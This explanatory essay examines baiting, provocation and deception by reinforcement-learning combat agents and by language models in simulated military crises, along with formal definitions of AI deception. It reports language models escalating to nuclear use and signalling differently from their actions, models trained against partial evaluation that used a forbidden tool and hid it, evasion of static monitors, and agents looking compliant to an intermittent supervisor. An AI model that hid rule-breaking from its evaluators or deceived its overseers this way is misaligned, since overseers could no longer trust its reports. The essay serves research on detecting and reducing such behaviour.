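Game theorists study this kind of encounter as the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can turn away or hold course. A driver who turns while the other holds loses the contest, and if neither turns, they crash. The table gives one player's payoff:

| | Other player turns | Other player holds |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 0 | −1 |
| Hold course | 1 | −L |

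L is how bad a player considers a crash relative to losing the pass, and it can differ between the two players. If the other player holds with probability p, holding earns (1 − p) − pL on average and turning earns −p, so holding is better when p is less than 1/L. A pilot who considers death 100 times as bad as losing the pass should hold only if the chance that the other player will hold is below 1%. An agent with an L of 0.5 does better by holding, whatever the other player does. A pilot who knows this should turn, because holding would cause a crash.

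Agents in simulated fights can easily have an L this low. In a zero-sum game, mutual destruction counts as a draw, so L is 0. The trials' simulator supplied a reward that did not count damage to the agent unless the agent was destroyed, although teams could train with their own rewards, as Lockheed's team did. A heavier penalty for being destroyed would raise L.

Holding course is a provocation when it benefits a player only if the other player turns. For the pilot with an L of 100, holding against a player that also holds is 99 points worse than turning, so that pilot would hold only to make the other turn. For the agent with an L of 0.5, holding is half a point better than turning even if the other player holds. This agent benefits when the other turns away, but it would have held anyway, so its move isn't a provocation. The agents best able to force others off course therefore have the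 least need for them to turn.

Tolerance of risk is enough to explain Heron's head-on attacks. The contest rules did not allow agents to learn during the tournament, so Heron's agent can't have developed the attack in response to the instructor's habits. It might still have learned in training that opponents tend to break off. There would be evidence for this if the agent attacked head-on more often against opponents that turn away than against equally good opponents that don't, but none of these accounts includes that comparison.

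### Drawing a missile from too far away

A provocation would be easier to recognise in a missile duel beyond visual range, where aircraft fight at distances of up to about 100 km. A missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so a distant target can often escape by turning away and diving into denser air, which slows the missile. An aircraft could therefore approach until the enemy fires from too far away, then turn and escape, leaving the enemy with one missile fewer. The approach would gain nothing if the enemy held its fire, so its value would depend entirely on the enemy's response.

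Provoking an enemy into firing from far away can be worthwhile because missiles are scarce. *BVR Sim* (2026), which presents a simulator for beyond-visual-range air combat, lists a finite supply of missiles and often irreversible decisions among the main features of these duels. Suppose an enemy has two missiles that each hit half the time from close range but only 10% of the time from far away. An aircraft that faces both at close range survives with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it draws one from far away and then faces the other at close range, it survives with probability 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

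Agents can learn to escape a missile. In *BVR Gym*, Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to dodge one launched from 40 to 80 km away. The agent received the launch location but not the missile's position, and its only reward was the distance by which the missile missed. It learned to descend into denser air and fly away from the launch point, as pilots practise doing.

Scukins and colleagues then gave an agent and an enemy aircraft two missiles each. The agent gained 1 point for shooting the enemy down and lost 1 if it was shot down, hit the ground or ran out of time. The enemy followed fixed rules that prioritized evading missiles over attacking. Early in training, the enemy's first missile usually hit the agent. As the agent learned to dodge that missile, the enemy fired its second more often, and the agent eventually won more fights than it lost.

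This pattern could come from an agent that deliberately drew the first shot or from one that merely survived it, since an enemy that hits with its first missile doesn't need a second. The evidence for a lure would be that the enemy fired from farther away than it would have at an aircraft simply coming in to attack. Scukins and colleagues report how often each side used its missiles and don't claim that the agent baited the enemy. An approach meant to draw fire would also look much like an ordinary attack, because the agent had to approach the enemy to use its own missiles, which the simulator launched automatically once conditions were right.

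*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) illustrates a similar sequence, in which trained aircraft evade missiles, turn to attack and launch their own. Their opponents again followed fixed rules. The evasion could be part of a lure, but attacking after surviving a missile makes sense even if the aircraft was not trying to draw fire.

### A study that names baiting

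In *DRG-MAPPO*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say that their agents learned to bait opponents. They trained pairs of aircraft, each with four missiles, to fight other pairs beyond visual range. One policy assigns each aircraft a role at fixed intervals, such as "leader" or "supporter", and another chooses its manoeuvres. In one illustrated fight, the supporter flies on towards the enemy to draw its fire while the leader moves round to attack from the side. Liu and colleagues call this an emergent "bait-and-flank" tactic.

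If the description is right, the tactic is a provocation, because the leader benefits when the enemy fires at the supporter. The reward function has no term that rewards an aircraft for drawing fire, and one term penalises it for being near an incoming missile. But another term rewards each aircraft at every step for flying towards its nearest enemy, and this reward grows as the distance shrinks. The supporter would have earned it by flying straight ahead even if nobody had fired at it.

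The picture therefore can't show that the supporter flew on in order to draw fire. Liu and colleagues also set out to produce this kind of teamwork, and their introduction gives decoy tactics as an example of what simpler programs fail to learn. That may have made them more likely to interpret the result as a decoy.

The paper doesn't report how often the supporter baited the enemy or whether the leader did worse when the enemy ignored the supporter. The trained program won up to 87% of its fights during training and an average of 69.9% in a tournament against other trained programs, but neither figure shows how much baiting contributed. The opponents in the illustrated fights followed fixed rules, so they may have fired at the supporter because it was closer. Drawing their fire would still be provocation if the trained pair had learned to exploit that response, but it might not work against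 opponents that choose their targets differently.

### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike a policy that only steers an aircraft, a language model can state a plan to provoke a rival. The models in the two studies below learned to predict text, and all but one then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. None was trained by reward to win the simulated war. The researchers instructed them in writing to act as national decision-makers.

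Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations over 14 turns in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, an early study using models that are now long out of date. In each run, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

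All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the whole simulation. In a scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of its actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none.

Every model also built up its nations' armed forces. The resulting arms race was provocation in the everyday sense but not the stricter one, because a nation that arms itself for protection doesn't benefit when its neighbour does the same.

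In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games between two nuclear-armed powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose at the same time, without seeing each other's move. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more severe one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

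At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Three times, a model reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its less extreme choices more severe. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% for Gemini. Claude's signals matched 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions went further than it had signalled. Not every mismatch was deceptive. In one of Payne's examples, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725 on the escalation scale, but an accident raised the recorded action to 1,000, the maximum.

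Opponents' responses matter more for judging provocation than whether the signals were honest. A nuclear threat is useful because it can make the other side back down, so it fits the definition when it draws that response. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and strikes, after which the opponent's next move was observable. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them and typically counter-escalated. This shows that the actions had an effect, but not that the models chose them for that effect or gained from it.

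The clearest sign of deliberate provocation is one model's comment that its reputation for unpredictability would keep its rival guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact". Payne attributes the comment to Gemini in the text, but the footnote places it in a game between two copies of Claude. The instructions described the leader whose role the model played as unpredictable, so the model did not invent that part of the plan. The comment doesn't show that the rival overreacted or that the model would have gained from an overreaction.

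GPT-5.2's play resembled the game of chicken more closely. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. When backing down before a deadline means certain defeat, a catastrophe is not much worse than turning away, so L falls towards 1 and holding course becomes more attractive. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may account for some of the change.

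A tactic that becomes common as a combat agent trains has usually preceded wins or other rewards. We can't infer the same when one of these language models escalates, because their training didn't reward them for winning crises. Payne thinks their strategic behaviour probably comes from human writing, including books on strategy. That writing contains many threats and bluffs, so the models had examples to imitate and their use of these tactics isn't emergent.

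Reinforcement learning may even have made the models less aggressive. GPT-4-Base, the only model in Rivera and colleagues' study not trained with RLHF, chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions in the scenario where GPT-4 chose none. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions and received less of the game's history. Payne likewise suspects that RLHF made GPT-5.2 restrained in games without a deadline, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

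## How does the reward change which tactics appear?

Changing one number in the reward can decide whether an agent learns to bait its opponent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft can fight a fixed opponent in two ways. Safe play wins 30% of fights and loses 10%. Baiting, in which the aircraft exposes itself to draw the opponent in, wins 50% and loses 30%. The other fights are draws. If a win earns 1, a loss costs k and a draw earns nothing, the average rewards are

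- safe play: 0.3 − 0.1k
- baiting: 0.5 − 0.3k

Baiting adds 20 percentage points to both the wins and the losses, so it is the better choice only when k is below 1:

| Cost of a loss (k) | Safe play | Baiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The opponent falls for the bait equally often in all three rows, so if a trained agent never baits, the reason may be the penalty for losing rather than a wary opponent. Baiting is the better choice when k is below the extra wins it brings divided by the extra losses. If baiting lost only 20% of fights, that threshold would be 2.

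The reward for a draw, d, also matters. Baiting is better when k is below 1 − 2d, so penalising draws favours it. In the missile duels that Scukins and colleagues simulated, the agent lost 1 point for running out of time, the same as for a defeat. With that scoring, safe play in this example would average −0.4 and baiting 0.

A large penalty for losing can also stop an agent from learning to fight. Suppose a win earns 1, a draw earns 0 and a loss earns −k. If a beginner wins 10% of fights and loses 30% when it attacks, but always draws when it stays away, attacking earns 0.1 − 0.3k on average. That is worse than staying away whenever k is above 1/3, so the beginner learns to keep its distance long before it is skilled enough to bait an opponent. This may explain why Greco's dogfighting agents landed no shots under a zero-sum reward.

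Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent had two shooting policies. The one rewarded more for close hits learned riskier attacks than the one rewarded equally for hits at any distance.

### When the opponent is learning too

If the opponent also learns, changing one side's reward can change the other side's behaviour instead. In the bluffing game, a weak attacker loses 2 if it advances and the defender fights. Suppose a designer tries to discourage bluffing by raising that loss to 4, without changing the defender's reward. Advancing and withdrawing are now equally good for the weak attacker when

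(1 − f) − 4f = −1

which gives f = 0.4. In the new equilibrium the defender fights 40% of the time instead of two thirds, but the weak attacker still bluffs a third of the time. That is the rate at which yielding and fighting are equally good for the defender, whose reward is the same as before.

To reduce bluffing, the designer has to change the defender's reward. Suppose yielding costs the defender 1.5 instead of 1, and the attacker's reward stays as it was originally. For every strong attacker that advances, b weak ones do, so fighting and yielding are equally good when

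−2 + 2b = −1.5(1 + b)

This gives b = 1/7, so the weak attacker now bluffs about 14% of the time.

During training, the first change would still seem to work for a while. The defender would keep fighting two thirds of the time, so bluffing would lose more than withdrawing and the attacker would bluff less. The defender would then learn to yield more often, and the bluffs would return. A researcher who stopped training before then could wrongly conclude that the penalty had eliminated bluffing.

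### Rewards along the way

Designers add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, to speed up learning, but these can discourage a tactic that would help the agent win. Suppose an aircraft earns 0.01 points for every step it spends within 1 km of its target, and 1 point for a win. If it feigns a withdrawal and spends 30 steps more than 1 km away, it misses out on 0.3 points. Ignoring the discount factor, the withdrawal is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points, whereas any increase would be enough without the shaping reward.

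The same reward can also discourage winning. An aircraft that stays near its target for 200 steps without firing earns 2 points, twice as much as it gets for a win. Someone looking at its plotted flight path might think it was toying with its opponent or waiting for an opening.

The effect of a shaping reward depends on its size. In the study of the drone with a net, the pursuer lost 0.001 points per step for each metre between its net and the evader. At a hundred steps a second, it loses about 0.1 points by staying 2 m farther away for half a second, which is small compared with the 10 points for a capture. The discount factor discouraged delay much more strongly, since postponing a guaranteed capture by half a second reduces its value from 10 points to about 6.

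### Shaping without changing the best policy

Designers can avoid this side effect with potential-based shaping. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi), which might be higher when the aircraft is closer to its target. When the aircraft moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 0.5 near the target and 0.2 far from it, and γ is 0.99. An aircraft that moves away gets 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.302, and then gets 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295 when it returns. With the second amount discounted by one step, the total is −0.00995. An aircraft that stays near the target gets −0.005 at each of the two steps, which also totals −0.00995 after discounting, so withdrawing and returning earns the same shaping reward as staying.

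This works for any path, because each state's potential enters the return twice with opposite signs. Over an episode of T steps, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero in the last state, only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

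For a single agent, this guarantee has four conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, not on the action.
- The shaping term uses the same γ as the return.
- The potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, including a timeout. In a task that never ends, γ must instead be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed limits.
- The environment, including the opponent's policy, stays the same.

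Breaking the third condition can reward unwanted behavior. If the potential were still 0.5 when a fight ended close to the target, the agent would earn a bonus for ending fights there, perhaps by ramming.

In a game, each player can have its own potential if each shaping term meets the first three conditions. With the other players' policies held fixed, shaping shifts a player's return by a constant, so its best replies don't change. The game therefore keeps the same Nash equilibria. But the guarantee doesn't cover which equilibrium training will reach, or whether it will reach one. Shaping can still affect how the two sides' policies cycle and which tactics they are using when training stops.

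Many rewards in combat studies don't have this form, including the drone pursuer's distance penalty and fuel penalties like the one reported for the satellite hunters. Designers usually want a fuel penalty to change the best policy, though. Bansal and colleagues instead phased out the shaping rewards for their wrestlers and kickers early in training. After that, the agents learned only from wins and losses, but they started from habits that the earlier rewards had helped form.

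### RAND's simulated air missions

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) at RAND, an American research organisation, trained agents to plan highly simplified attacks on surface-to-air missile sites. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, they connected learning algorithms to a standard US Department of Defense combat simulator. They saw that rewards influenced the agents, and warn that reward functions can "drastically change AI behavior in often unexpected ways" and that designers need to make these functions reflect risk and intent accurately. In the baiting example, k expresses the designer's attitude to risk. If k is 0.5 only because that made training faster, the agent will take gambles that its users may not want.

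The agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft taking advantage of the effects of jammers or decoys on a missile site. Decoys are meant to mislead, so the agents learned to use a deceptive tool that the designers had given them rather than inventing deception.

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a later RAND report by Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), adds that people unfamiliar with mission planning may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so fail to write a suitable reward. The report also found that AI planners typically did worse than conventional optimisation, although they could respond better to changing threats. An odd detour in a learned route may therefore just be poor planning.

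Chance can also distort a reward. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues found that simulated air-combat agents sometimes received the wrong reward or punishment because missile hits were partly random. Suppose a shot set up by a lure hits 80% of the time and an ordinary shot hits 40% of the time. If an agent tries each once, there is an 8% chance that the ordinary shot hits and the shot set up by the lure misses. Such errors average out over many fights, but in a short training run they can make a good tactic look bad. Toubman and colleagues proposed a reward that accounts for the probability of a hit.

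### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known account of a reward going wrong in a military simulation describes events that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain that a drone in a simulation had killed its operator for keeping it from its objective. According to Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, he said the drone then lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower instead.

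The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator in Air Force Test* covered the story and later added a correction. Hamilton had told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, so the story is not evidence of what any trained agent has done. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* dates the society's notice to 2 June.

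As a thought experiment, the drone story shows that penalizing one harmful shortcut can leave another open. But a real agent could learn this behaviour only if the simulation let it hit the operator or the tower, and if doing so stopped the operator's orders from lowering its score. It would also have to hit one of them by chance during training and then score more. Even then, the behaviour wouldn't be deceptive, because the drone attacks openly.

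### Rewarding deception directly

Designers can reward an agent for misleading others. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) trained agents to reach a goal while hiding from an observer which of two places was the goal and which was a decoy. A graph neural network, which works on points and the links between them, chose each step using only the nearby part of the map.

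They trained two kinds of agent. The first exaggerates, which means it heads for the decoy to make it look like the goal. Its bonus at each new point on the route is

P(decoy) − P(true goal)

where P is the probability that a modelled observer gives each place. If the observer is 80% sure that the agent is going to the decoy, the bonus is 0.6. The model assumes that travellers tend to take low-cost routes, so a move towards the decoy makes the decoy seem more likely.

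The second kind of agent stays ambiguous for as long as possible. Fatemi and colleagues first tried a bonus based on the observer's probabilities, but the agent had trouble learning from it because the signal was weak far from the goals. They replaced it with one based on distance:

1 − |distance to decoy − distance to true goal| / distance between the two

This bonus is 1 when the agent is equally far from both places and 0 when the agent is at either one, so it rewards the agent for walking a line between them. The bonus doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs.

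Both kinds of agent also earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 if they were late. An agent that didn't arrive in time also lost its deception bonuses, so misleading the observer could not make up for failing the task.

After training on six small grid maps, the agents could mislead the modelled observer on larger maps they had never seen, and in a simulated forest. How much they misled it depended on the time limit. The exaggerating agent took the shortest path when it had no time to spare, and made increasingly deceptive detours when given 30, 60 or 90 extra steps. In the pictured tests on new grid maps, every exaggerated route passed the decoy first, but the researchers had chosen the starting points and goals to show this ability. In the forest, the ambiguous agent sometimes used extra time to add small bends to its path without becoming more ambiguous. The researchers suggest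 this may be a side effect of training it to maximise its reward.

The fleeing drone that reportedly learned to feint received no such bonus. A feint could help it only if the pursuer responded badly, so training did not reward feints that failed to fool the pursuer. Fatemi and colleagues' agents received their bonuses whether or not anyone was watching. Their detours show that reinforcement learning can produce misleading routes when it rewards them, but not that such routes would help against a real opponent.

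Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) also wrote deception into the objective in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*. Their boat and drone usually reached a private goal while appearing broadly compliant to a supervisor who checked only occasionally.

### When the person who can be misled sets the reward

Misleading the opponent in a simulated fight helps an agent only by changing what the opponent does next, whereas misleading whoever scores the agent's work raises its reward directly.

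*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem using two averages. J is the average return a policy would get from an evaluator who saw everything, and J_obs is the average return it gets from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. The evaluation error is J_obs − J. Suppose an honest policy has a J of 0.7 and a J_obs of 0.7, while a dishonest one has a J of 0.4 and a J_obs of 0.8. Training on J_obs favours the dishonest policy, because its evaluation error of 0.4 is larger than the 0.3 difference in J.

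Li and colleagues trained three small language models on tasks where the reward depended mainly on the visible result. In one task, the models answered factual questions and had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. In another, they played professionals who had made a mistake or had a hidden motive, and a user questioned them about it. The results before and after training were:

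| Model | Used forbidden tool, before | Used forbidden tool, after | Used it and hid the fact, after | Deceptive in role-play, before | Deceptive in role-play, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 7.4% | 80.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.2% | 69.0% | 30.9% |

In Li and colleagues' own figures, training drove the deception rate to nearly 100% only for use of the forbidden tool, though they write that it did so in all their tasks. Even there, the models presented the tool's answers as ordinary search results in at most 15% of cases. The models mostly learned to break a rule that the reward didn't enforce. In the role-play, two of the three models became less deceptive. In a third task, online shopping, the models used restricted tools less often after training than before, though still about once per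 episode.

The proposed remedy is to train a second model, the monitor, alongside the first. The monitor reads the complete record of what the agent did and points out any deception, citing evidence. A third model, the verifier, checks the accusation. The agent's reward becomes

R − λV

where R is the ordinary reward, V is the verifier's score for a proven accusation, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. If R is at most 1, V is 1 and λ is 1.5, an agent caught cheating ends up with −0.5 at best, which is worse than the 0 it would get for failing honestly.

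With this method, all three models stopped using the forbidden tool. They answered 38 to 47% of the questions correctly without it, up from 16 to 33% before training. Deception in the role-play fell to between 6 and 9%, though with wide margins of error. The method also worked when a smaller model monitored the largest one. Monitors that didn't learn during training gave less consistent results, because agents could eventually learn to evade them.

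The verifier also has to be reliable. When the researchers removed a simple check that the cited evidence appeared in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden tool 99.9% of the time. Agents have less reason to be honest when false accusations often get them penalized anyway.

### Why combat training is different

Li and colleagues' results don't show that agents trained to win simulated fights will deceive their operators. In most of these fights, the simulator calculates the reward from the true state of the game, including where every aircraft is and which one has been hit, so J_obs equals J for every policy. The agent therefore can't raise its score by giving anyone a false impression of what it did. The reward may still fail to express what the designer wants, as with the aircraft that stays near its target without firing.

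Most combat agents also have no way to mislead an operator during training. The drone with a net controls only its own flight, and the only other agent in its simulated world is its opponent. Training can't reinforce false reports because the drone can't make reports at all. Li and colleagues' models, by contrast, wrote answers to a user and could raise their reward by taking a forbidden shortcut.

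The risk would be greater if people or another AI model scored fights from incomplete recordings. If Chen had been right that an AI "critic" judged each round of the satellite chase, the hunters might have gained by making a poor chase look good. An agent that earns points for reporting its own kills would have a similar incentive to exaggerate.

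## When is a misleading manoeuvre deception, and when is it only a tactic?

A manoeuvre that misleads an opponent can be both a tactic and a deception, because "tactic" describes what a move is for and "deception" describes how it works. Researchers mostly agree that deception involves a false belief, but definitions differ on whether it also requires an intention, a benefit to the deceiver or a loss to the victim. The same feint can therefore count as deception in one paper and not in another.

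In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) recount how philosophers have disagreed over the definition of deception. The traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers people who mislead others by mistake, so some philosophers require an intention to mislead. Others also count keeping someone from learning the truth as deception. Definitions that require a false statement are of little use in simulated combat, because the aircraft make no statements.

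### Deception without intention

Functional deception is behaviour that benefits an agent because others draw a false conclusion from it. The idea comes from the study of animal signals. A plover, for instance, drags a wing as if it were broken. A fox follows it away from the nest because a bird with a broken wing is easy to catch, and the chicks survive. The definition applies whether or not the plover understands what it is doing.

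The 2025 survey *AI Deception* turns this idea into a formal definition for software. At time t, a signaller emits a signal Yₜ, which can be an action as well as a message. A receiver then forms a belief Xₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- Aₜ brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
- Aₜ is a rational response to Xₜ, given the limits of the receiver's reasoning.
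- Xₜ differs from what the signaller believes.

In the Stratego match where DeepNash's Scout chased an 8, the chase was the signal, and the opponent apparently believed the Scout was the 10. Given that belief, it was rational to bring up the Spy, and DeepNash gained by capturing it. Because deception requires a rational response, it excludes malfunctions such as that of the simulated runner that failed when its opponent lay on the ground.

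The condition about the signaller's belief is harder to apply, because a network that outputs thrust commands doesn't obviously believe anything. Under this condition, an agent can also deceive an opponent into a true belief. Suppose a squadron fakes radio traffic to suggest that reinforcements are close, not knowing that they really are. The enemy's belief is true, but it differs from the squadron's, so the faked traffic can still count as deceptive. Elsewhere the survey refers only to false beliefs. That version suits simulated combat better, because researchers can check a belief against the simulator's record.

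An agent can also benefit from a false belief by accident. The survey gives three signs that a misleading signal is more than a lucky error: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, it recurs in similar situations, and changing it changes what the receiver believes and does. By this standard, a drone deceives its pursuer if it wobbles more often in situations where the pursuer overreacts, and it escapes because of the overreaction. A single wobble followed by a lucky escape would not be enough.

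Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in an earlier survey also called *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than the truth. "Systematic" excludes isolated accidents. Combat agents easily meet the outcome condition because their training rewards winning. The researchers say that what matters for managing risk is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. Most people would call a boxer's feint deceptive, so the definition covers any feint that regularly fools opponents.

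The survey's examples vary widely. Pluribus, a poker program, made a large bet without the best cards and scared professional players into folding. Cicero, Meta's program for the game Diplomacy, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues also include AlphaStar's supposed feints in StarCraft II, but they cite a 2019 Vox news article for these, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

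### Intention defined through behaviour

An agent deceives intentionally when it causes a false belief as a means to its end. To apply this to software, researchers need a definition of intention that doesn't depend on reading a mind. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses one based on how an agent's policy would change if its incentives were different. The paper restates definitions from Ward's earlier work with other researchers on structural causal games, which represent a game as a diagram with arrows showing what affects what.

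Their example is a small war game. A signaller, S, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. A second player, T, sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack. S also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. T gets 1 point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

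In the equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending but only 1 by retreating, because T would then attack. T is right to hold back when S defends, because nine in ten defenders are strong.

Let φ (phi) be the proposition that S is strong. The definitions are:

- An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. T holds back, as it would if it could see that S was strong, and it would attack if it could see that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, and when S is weak this belief is false.
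- An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy were the outcome certain anyway. If T were never going to attack, a weak S would get 3 points by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack.
- S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about φ, and S does not believe φ.

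S defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on φ. A weak S therefore meets the last of these conditions, and so it deceives T.

This is a broad notion of belief. T may know that one defender in ten is weak. It put the chance that S was strong at 90% before S moved, and it still does afterwards. If deception means changing someone's mind, a weak S that defends hasn't deceived anyone. Instead, it has kept T from learning that S is weak, which T would have learned if weak signallers retreated and strong ones defended.

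Because the definitions refer only to behaviour, a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that tests every possible starting condition of a small game, and trained S with a simple form of reinforcement learning against a fixed T. S learned to deceive without the check, but learned the best honest policy when they used it during training to reject deceptive policies.

Training S as if its action could not affect T made S honest in the war game but failed in another game, where T had to guess a number that only S could see. S earned points when T guessed correctly, and one time in ten it could earn more by making T guess wrong. With no way to influence T, S could not affect its own score and learned nothing. Preventing an agent from influencing others therefore also prevents it from communicating honestly.

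The definition of intention is harder to apply to a real manoeuvre, which may have several benefits. Suppose that turning away lulls the satellites' target and also saves fuel. The satellites would then turn away even if the target were certain to relax anyway, so the simple test used in the war game would find no intention to lull it. The test also needs an honest policy to compare with the agent's. In the war game, that policy is to defend when strong and retreat when weak, but it isn't clear what an honest flight path would be in a chase.

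### Deception as a loss to the opponent

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by what it costs the person who is misled. They write in terms of a speaker and a listener, but the speaker's messages could equally be manoeuvres. The listener's regret is

E[Σ r(s, aₜ⁰)] − E[Σ r(s, aₜ)]

Here s is the true state of the world and r is the listener's reward. The action aₜ is what the listener does at step t after updating its beliefs, and aₜ⁰ is what it would have done on the beliefs it held before the speaker acted. E means the average, and Σ adds up the steps. The speaker is deceptive if regret is positive, altruistic if it is negative, and neutral if it is zero. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation of the sign.)

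Suppose the satellites' target would escape in 40% of chases if it ignored the hunters' retreat and in 30% if it responded (these figures are invented). If an escape is worth 1 point, the target's regret for responding is 0.1. The hunters' intentions don't affect this figure, so an aircraft that swerved because of a faulty engine could also cause its opponent regret.

In the war game, regret is zero because T holds back when S defends, just as it would have without any signal, since S is usually strong. A weak S that defends is therefore deceptive under the causal-game definition and neutral under this one. The definitions differ because regret compares T's result with what T would have got by ignoring S, rather than with what it would have got if S had been honest.

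*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on resisting deceptive opponents, compares the target with a more sophisticated player who can see through the bluff. If such a player would escape in 60% of the chases, the target's loss is 0.3 instead of 0.1. A measure of how deceptive a manoeuvre was therefore means little unless researchers say what comparison they used.

The listener's reward in the regret formula can also stand for the accuracy of its beliefs. The 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues measures this directly, as belief misalignment:

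(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)/n

In this formula, φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's probabilities for those facts are b₀ at the start and bₙ after the speaker's n statements. The double bars mean the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. Suppose the list has one fact, that the hunters will come back, and it is true. If one manoeuvre lowers the target's probability for it from 0.8 to 0.1, the error grows from 0.2 to 0.9, so the misalignment is 0.7.

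Both studies compared their measures with people's judgements. In the 2024 study, 50 people rated how deceptive a speaker was in three kinds of conversation. For a house sale, the ratings correlated at 0.67 with regret about beliefs and 0.34 with regret about payoffs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two measures combined correlated at 0.70 for the house sale, but only 0.37 for nutrition advice and 0.48 for small talk. In the 2025 study, belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings, compared with 0.74 for a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction.

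People therefore seem to judge deception more by false beliefs than by losses, at least in conversation. They might judge a fight differently, because each side expects the other to try to mislead it.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

An older classification, from Bell and Whaley's writing on deception in war and elsewhere, divides deception by method into hiding what is real and showing what is false. Masters and Sardina applied the same division to path planning, where hiding the real goal is called dissimulation and suggesting a false one is called simulation. Fatemi and colleagues trained ambiguous agents, which hid the real goal, and exaggerating agents, which suggested a false one.

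The division matters because hiding something doesn't always create a false belief. An observer who gives each of two possible goals a 50% probability is uncertain but not mistaken. Park and colleagues' definition therefore doesn't cover an agent that only keeps observers guessing. Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2021), in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications*, define deception as giving false information or hiding true information, which does cover such an agent. They asked 60 people to guess which of two targets a simulated robot was heading for, and scored the participants' error and confusion separately.

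They also report that the direct route misled people who had already seen the robot's tricks. A manoeuvre's shape therefore doesn't determine whether it is deceptive. An aircraft that flies straight at its target can mislead an opponent that expects a feint.

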